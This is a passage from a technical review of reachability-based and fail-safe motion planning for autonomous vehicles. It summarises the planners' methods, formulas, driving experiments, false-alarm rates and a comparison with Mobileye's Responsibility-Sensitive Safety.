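A simpler remedy is to return to sampling and use the reachable set to decide where to sample. In *Sampling-Based Optimal Trajectory Generation for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reachable Sets*, Würsching and Althoff take the range of possible final speeds from the set, then the range of sideways positions for each lengthwise motion. They check every candidate separately for collisions and drivability, so an inaccurate set slows planning but doesn't make the chosen trajectory unsafe.

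In the second planning cycle of a tight swerve around a stationary obstacle, their planner needed 105 trajectories and 0.084 seconds, while the version with fixed sampling ranges needed 2,754 trajectories and 4.265 seconds. Their planner still had to discard 74 of the 105 candidates. In the first cycle, it needed 504 trajectories and 0.445 seconds, which is longer than the 0.3 seconds between cycles. Once the car had passed the obstacle, the two versions took about the same time.

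Ranking corridors by area is another shortcut, and it may favour a wide stretch of road behind a lorry over a narrow but comfortable way past it. Schäfer and colleagues' method can penalise a corridor it has already found and search again, which makes it more likely to find a different manoeuvre. The planner must still optimise a trajectory for each corridor to determine which is better.

All of these corridor methods leave gaps between time steps, which are 0.2 seconds long in the 2021 planner. Schäfer and colleagues recommend passing the finished trajectory to the group's online verification, which covers those gaps.

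### Planning for several predictions

All these planners also depend on the traffic prediction. Planning for only the most likely behaviour can cause a collision, while a single plan that suits every predicted behaviour may leave the car waiting. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, by researchers in Berlin and at the supplier Continental, presents a planner that keeps several plans available and computes reachable sets lane by lane, as Kochdumper and Bak did in 2023.

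A neural network predicts six possible trajectories for each surrounding vehicle. The program finds the largest corridor for each prediction and merges corridors that overlap enough, keeping only the space they share. Each remaining corridor becomes a branch of the plan. All branches begin with the same steering and acceleration, so the car can observe the other vehicles before following one branch.

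The reachable sets also determine how long the car can wait before choosing a corridor. At one simulated junction, the car needed 1.7 seconds to be sure enough of other road users' behaviour, but it could keep both corridors open for only 0.9 seconds. The program therefore replaced the faster corridor with a more cautious one that let the car wait long enough.

In 100 simulated merges, with traffic that followed a standard driver model, the planner with two branches succeeded 96 times, gave up 4 times and had no collisions. A planner that used only the most likely prediction succeeded 87 times and collided 6 times. A more cautious planner, which made a single plan for the four most likely predictions, also had no collisions but gave up 13 times. The two-branch planner's advantage over this cautious planner therefore comes mostly from being able to decide later.

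### Learned proposals

Two other recent planners start with a trajectory proposed by a learned system. Huang and colleagues train such a system by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for good behaviour. The proposed trajectory can end outside the reachable set, so they move it inside and then optimise it. In a motorway scene, the optimisation took 0.2 seconds and reduced the maximum jerk from 6 to 4 m/s³. The examples show how the parts work together but are too few to show how often the method succeeds.

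SanDRA is a language-model system by Lin and colleagues. For comparison, the team also ran DiLu, a language-model driver without reachability checks. DiLu completed between 53% and 93% of its highway trials without a collision, depending on the traffic. In its collision-free trials with set-based prediction, SanDRA looked only 1.6 seconds ahead, but 3 seconds ahead when it used the most likely prediction.

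The safer prediction made the driving rougher. Without traffic rules in the check, the car complied with the rule against unnecessary hard braking in only about half of the time steps. Adding the rules improved compliance but made the car slower. In the lightest traffic, the average distance it travelled fell from 114 to 86 metres, and it used emergency braking in 26% of the time steps instead of 4%. Lin and colleagues attribute much of the emergency braking to the simulator, which often started the car too close to the vehicle ahead.

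They also checked all twelve possible combinations of actions without the language model, and this took less time than the model needed to answer. The language model therefore does not save computing time, but it ranks the actions and takes account of requests such as driving cautiously.

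## Keeping a fail-safe trajectory ready

A planner that considers only the likely behaviour of other road users risks a collision, while one that avoids everything they could do may have no free space left to drive in. In *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Magdici and Althoff proposed combining the two approaches. The ego vehicle follows a comfortable intended trajectory, planned against the likely behaviour, and keeps a fail-safe trajectory ready that avoids everywhere the other road users could go according to a set-based prediction.

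### Two trajectories at every step

The planner works in steps of half a second. It compares the path of the vehicle ahead with the centre lines of the lanes, estimates which lane the driver is heading for and extrapolates that motion over five seconds. It then computes an intended trajectory that avoids the extrapolated path and stays near the middle of a lane, penalising hard acceleration and abrupt steering. If it finds none in the automated vehicle's current lane, it tries the neighbouring lanes, which produces a lane change.

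The fail-safe trajectory branches off from the intended one after a short distance. The planner computes it in much the same way, but penalises speed, so that the car brakes, and treats the whole region that the other vehicle could occupy as an obstacle. The car may drive the next short piece of the intended trajectory only if a fail-safe trajectory continues from the end of that piece.

The safety argument is an induction. It assumes that the car starts with a verified pair, a short piece of intended trajectory followed by a fail-safe one. While the car drives the first piece, the planner looks for a new pair. If it finds one, the car again has a verified pair. If not, the car continues onto the fail-safe trajectory it already has, which the planner has checked against everything other road users might do in the meantime. The car therefore always has a verified trajectory to follow, even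 if the planner fails at many steps in a row. The argument requires every fail-safe trajectory to be safe to its end, and the car to remain safe afterwards.

Magdici and Althoff tested the planner on traffic recorded on the US 101 highway in Los Angeles, with a simulated ego vehicle placed behind the recorded cars. The ego vehicle started at 20 m/s, 37 metres behind a car travelling at 13.5 m/s, and moved left to overtake. After 4.5 seconds the other car also moved left. The ego vehicle crashed into it when it had no fail-safe trajectory, but braked and steered hard enough to avoid it when it had one. The third simulation added a second car, 49 metres ahead at 13 m/s. The first car moved left as before, and the ego vehicle again avoided it. At 11 seconds the second car began to change lanes but gave up half a second later, and the ego vehicle continued as planned.

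These runs illustrate the mechanism well, but they contain only one serious surprise, and their settings do not support the full guarantee. Stopping from 20 m/s at 10 m/s² takes two seconds, but the set-based prediction covered only one. If the two cars are 8 metres apart at the speeds above and both brake at 10 m/s², the gap shrinks by 6.5 metres every second. After one second, 1.5 metres remain and the check finds no collision, but the cars collide about a quarter of a second later.

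Magdici and Althoff also ignore vehicles behind the ego vehicle, because drivers must not run into the car in front. That is reasonable as long as the ego vehicle stays in its lane. If the fail-safe trajectory swerves into another lane, however, the ego vehicle may cut off a faster car and cause a collision. Magdici and Althoff give no computation times, so it is unclear whether the planner could have run fast enough for real traffic.

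### States that stay safe

A fail-safe trajectory must end in a state that remains safe indefinitely. *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek and Althoff, 2018) defines the set of such states, the invariably safe set, recursively. A state belongs to the set if a collision-free trajectory leads from it to another state in the set. The recursion starts from a safe state that Pek and Althoff take from traffic law: standing still a short distance behind a stopped vehicle. Working backwards in time from there, one can add every state from which the car can reach the set without a collision.

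Computing the exact set takes too long in traffic, so they use an under-approximation based on two distances. The first is the gap the car needs in order to stop behind a vehicle that brakes fully:

d_brake = v²/(2a) − v_b²/(2a_b) + δv

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, a its braking deceleration and δ its reaction time, while v_b and a_b are the speed and deceleration of the vehicle ahead. The formula applies if the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the ego vehicle. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and the values from the example above, the gap has to be at least 16.9 metres, so the car 8 metres behind is already too close.

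The second distance is the gap needed to swerve into the next lane instead. If the car has to move sideways by w and can accelerate sideways by a_side, this takes

t = √(2w/a_side) + δ

seconds. The car needs a gap of v·t, minus the distance the vehicle ahead covers while braking during that time. Which distance is shorter depends on the speed. Take a stationary obstacle, a lane 3.5 metres wide, 10 m/s² of braking, 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration and reaction times of 0.3 seconds. At 10 m/s the car needs 8 metres to stop and 12 to swerve, but at 30 m/s it needs 54 metres to stop and only 37 to swerve.

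A state belongs to the computed set if the car has enough distance to brake, or enough distance to swerve and enough room in the other lane. The set leaves out some safe states in which only a combination of braking and swerving still works. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of road users.

The invariably safe set also gives the time-to-react, the latest moment on the intended trajectory at which a safe evasive manoeuvre still exists. This is the last moment at which the car is inside the set. Because the computed set underestimates the true one, the computed time-to-react may be too early but not too late.

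### From time-to-react to a safe stop

Three years later, Pek and Althoff built these sets into a complete verification method in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. The method accepts an intended trajectory from any planner and keeps the part before the time-to-react. From that point it plans a fail-safe trajectory, which must avoid the set-based prediction for five seconds and end in an invariably safe state. The prediction no longer has to cover all future time, because the distance rules guarantee safety after it ends. The induction starts with the car at a standstill, where it stays until the program has verified a first trajectory.

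The program first checks whether braking alone avoids every predicted region, since passengers generally prefer braking to a sudden swerve. If braking is not enough, the program calculates how long the car would take to reach a region at constant speed, and how much sideways acceleration it needs to leave the lane by then. A car that has 1.5 seconds to move 3.5 metres sideways, with a steering delay of 0.3 seconds, needs a sideways acceleration of 4.9 m/s². The tyres share their grip between steering and braking, so if they can provide 8 m/s² in total, 6.4 m/s² remain for braking.

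With these limits fixed, the program optimises the speed and then the steering, as Manzinger and her co-authors do. The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, but the solver accepts only straight-line limits, so the program replaces the curve with several straight lines that never require less distance than the curve does. When the fail-safe trajectory changes lanes, the car also has to stay clear of the vehicles behind it in the new lane, which partly fixes the weakness in the 2016 planner. When the car stays in its own lane, the program still relies on following drivers to keep their distance.

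Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series at speeds of up to 15 m/s and describe three of them. In the first, they replaced the intended planner with a deliberately bad one, which picked random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored obstacles. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped it directly in front of the dummy. In the second, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In the third, a foam pedestrian dummy with simulated movements stepped into the lane, and the team timed the step so that the BMW had to swerve and not just brake.

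Verification took 13, 26 and 23 milliseconds in these three cases, fast enough to repeat many times a second. The car's sideways acceleration never exceeded 4.8 m/s² in any experiment. The tests are good evidence that a real car can drive the fail-safe trajectories, but weaker evidence that the method copes with real people, because in the three cases described the other road users were dummies or existed only in software.

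### A human driver under the same check

A safety system that intervenes too often would be of little use, so Pek and Althoff also tested how often theirs would do so in ordinary traffic. On an afternoon in March 2019 a person drove the BMW four times along a 17-kilometre route between Unterschleißheim and Munich. The team then ran the verification on the recordings, treating the driver's current steering and acceleration as the intended trajectory. In the drive with the most interventions, the program made 6,157 checks and could not verify 101 of them, or 1.64%. Pek and Althoff examined each one by hand:

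| Cause | Checks | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| Position or motion of others too uncertain | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | False alarm |
| Solver failed although a trajectory existed | 14 | False alarm |
| Vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | False alarm |

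By this count, 54 of the 101 interventions were false alarms. Whether the 18 cases of uncertainty were also false alarms is debatable. A car that cannot tell where other road users are should be careful, but a passenger who sees an empty road would call the braking unnecessary. If those cases are included, false alarms make up 71% of the interventions.

The table counts checks, and one situation can fail several of them. All seven map failures, for example, came from a single vehicle turning into a car park. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%, which Pek and Althoff think passengers would hardly notice, though a driver close behind might notice it more. Most of the false alarms also have a clear remedy, because 33 of them came from predicting that other vehicles would turn across the BMW's path when the BMW had priority.

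### What legal safety covers

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aim for legal safety, as Althoff and Dolan did. A legally safe vehicle may be in an accident but never causes one. In *Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles with Safety Guarantees*, Breşug (2021) considers a stronger guarantee impossible because an automated vehicle shares the road with drivers it cannot control.

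Traffic law is less precise than the word "legal" suggests. Breşug points out that German law requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes, but gives no formula. Programmers have to choose reaction times and acceleration limits, and the proof holds only for those choices. The prediction in the BMW experiments assumed that other vehicles would accelerate or brake at no more than 5 m/s² and that pedestrians would move at no more than 2 m/s. Cars can brake much harder on a dry road, and a running child is faster. Higher limits would make the guarantee more realistic, but they would also enlarge the predicted regions and cause more interventions.

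If the program lacks a traffic rule, as it does with right of way, it predicts too large a region for other road users and the car brakes unnecessarily. The predicted region is too small when someone breaks a rule the program assumes, and the car may have too little time left to react once the program detects the violation and enlarges the region.

Another weakness is that Pek and Althoff assume the sensors detect an obstacle as soon as it enters their field of view. For the area beyond it, the 2018 method places imaginary stationary obstacles at the edge of the view, so that the car can always stop within the distance its sensors cover. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, also accounts for uncertain measurements and disturbances acting on the car. None of these measures helps if the sensors completely miss a cyclist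 in plain view.

### Reducing over-caution

The 2020 paper addresses the criticism that the method is too cautious with tests on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The program produced no unsafe route in any of them, according to Scimex's press summary, *Self-driving cars drive more safely with new algorithm*. In TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, Althoff says the simulations also showed no loss of driving performance. That is a strong claim given the false alarms on the road to Munich, unless slowdowns of a second or two are ignored. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) adds a user study with adaptive cruise control, in which the safety layer made passengers feel safer and more comfortable. Cruise control only regulates speed, however, so the study does not show how people would react to a sudden swerve.

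Another group in Munich let the intended trajectory take more risk and relied on the backup for safety. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving*, Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues use a planner that accepts a limited probability of conflict with other vehicles. The car carries out the planner's next command only if a fail-safe trajectory will still exist afterwards. In a simulated motorway scene with a target speed of 27 m/s, the fail-safe planner alone stayed behind a car travelling at 20 m/s, while the two planners together overtook it. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the group designed the fail-safe planner not to start overtaking.

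In an emergency scene, a car braked to a standstill and another swerved around it towards the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle collided when it used the bold planner alone, but with the combination it moved back into its lane and waited. The combination also completed 1,000 random simulations without a collision, but the other vehicles kept a constant speed and stayed in their lanes, so the runs hardly tested the guarantee. The two optimisations took 0.26 seconds on average in the ordinary scene and 0.37 in the emergency, longer than the 0.2 seconds between steps. Brüdigam and colleagues expect a faster solver to help. Until then, the ego vehicle could treat a late result as a failure and use its previous backup, which is safe but would make it more cautious.

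Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, shrink the predicted regions instead. Their program initially assumes that each driver accelerates and brakes very gently, at no more than about 0.2 m/s², and enlarges the range for any driver who exceeds it. In simulations based on recorded highway traffic, the car averaged 19.31 m/s with these learned sets and 15.75 m/s with fixed worst-case sets. It had no collisions with either, but its smallest distance to another vehicle was 1.48 metres with the learned sets, compared with 6.53 metres with the fixed ones.

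The higher speed comes with a weaker guarantee. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if drivers stay within the learned range. A driver who has been gentle for a minute can still brake hard, and the program cannot account for this until it happens. Starting with the full physical range would remove this weakness, but it would also remove the gain in speed, because the program never narrows the range.

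### Comparison with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, has its own model for deciding when an automated car is driving safely, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published it in 2017. RSS translates traffic rules into minimum distances ahead and to the side. When the distance to another vehicle becomes too short, the car must respond, for example by braking.

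Pek and Althoff object that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) assumes other road users follow common-sense rules, which they may not do, and that it lacks a formal specification against which a program could verify trajectories during the drive. The first objection applies in part to their own method, since legal safety also depends on others following rules, although their prediction adapts to a driver who has broken one. The second objection is disputable because Mobileye's researchers present RSS as a formal model with explicit distances, and the fail-safe method itself relies on the same kind of braking distance.

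RSS is simpler. A program can compare distances between pairs of vehicles without solving an optimisation problem, and a regulator can read the rule directly. The fail-safe method requires more computation, but it produces a complete trajectory that avoids all the predicted regions at once and can include swerving. Pek and Althoff did not run both methods on the same scenes, so their paper does not show which is safer or interferes less.

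### The step to production cars

BMW supported the driving experiments and helped to fund the 2020 paper. According to Pek and Althoff, series production has to wait until authorities regulate the safety of autonomous vehicles, after which manufacturers could have the method certified. Certifying only the safety layer would let a manufacturer change the intended planner without proving its safety again. *Online Verification Enabling Approval of Driving Functions*, also from TUM, applies this idea to software that changes often or contains artificial intelligence, which current safety standards cannot handle. Its verification module, the Supervisor, monitors the planner of an autonomous race car, which is a research vehicle like the BMW and the group's own EDGAR.
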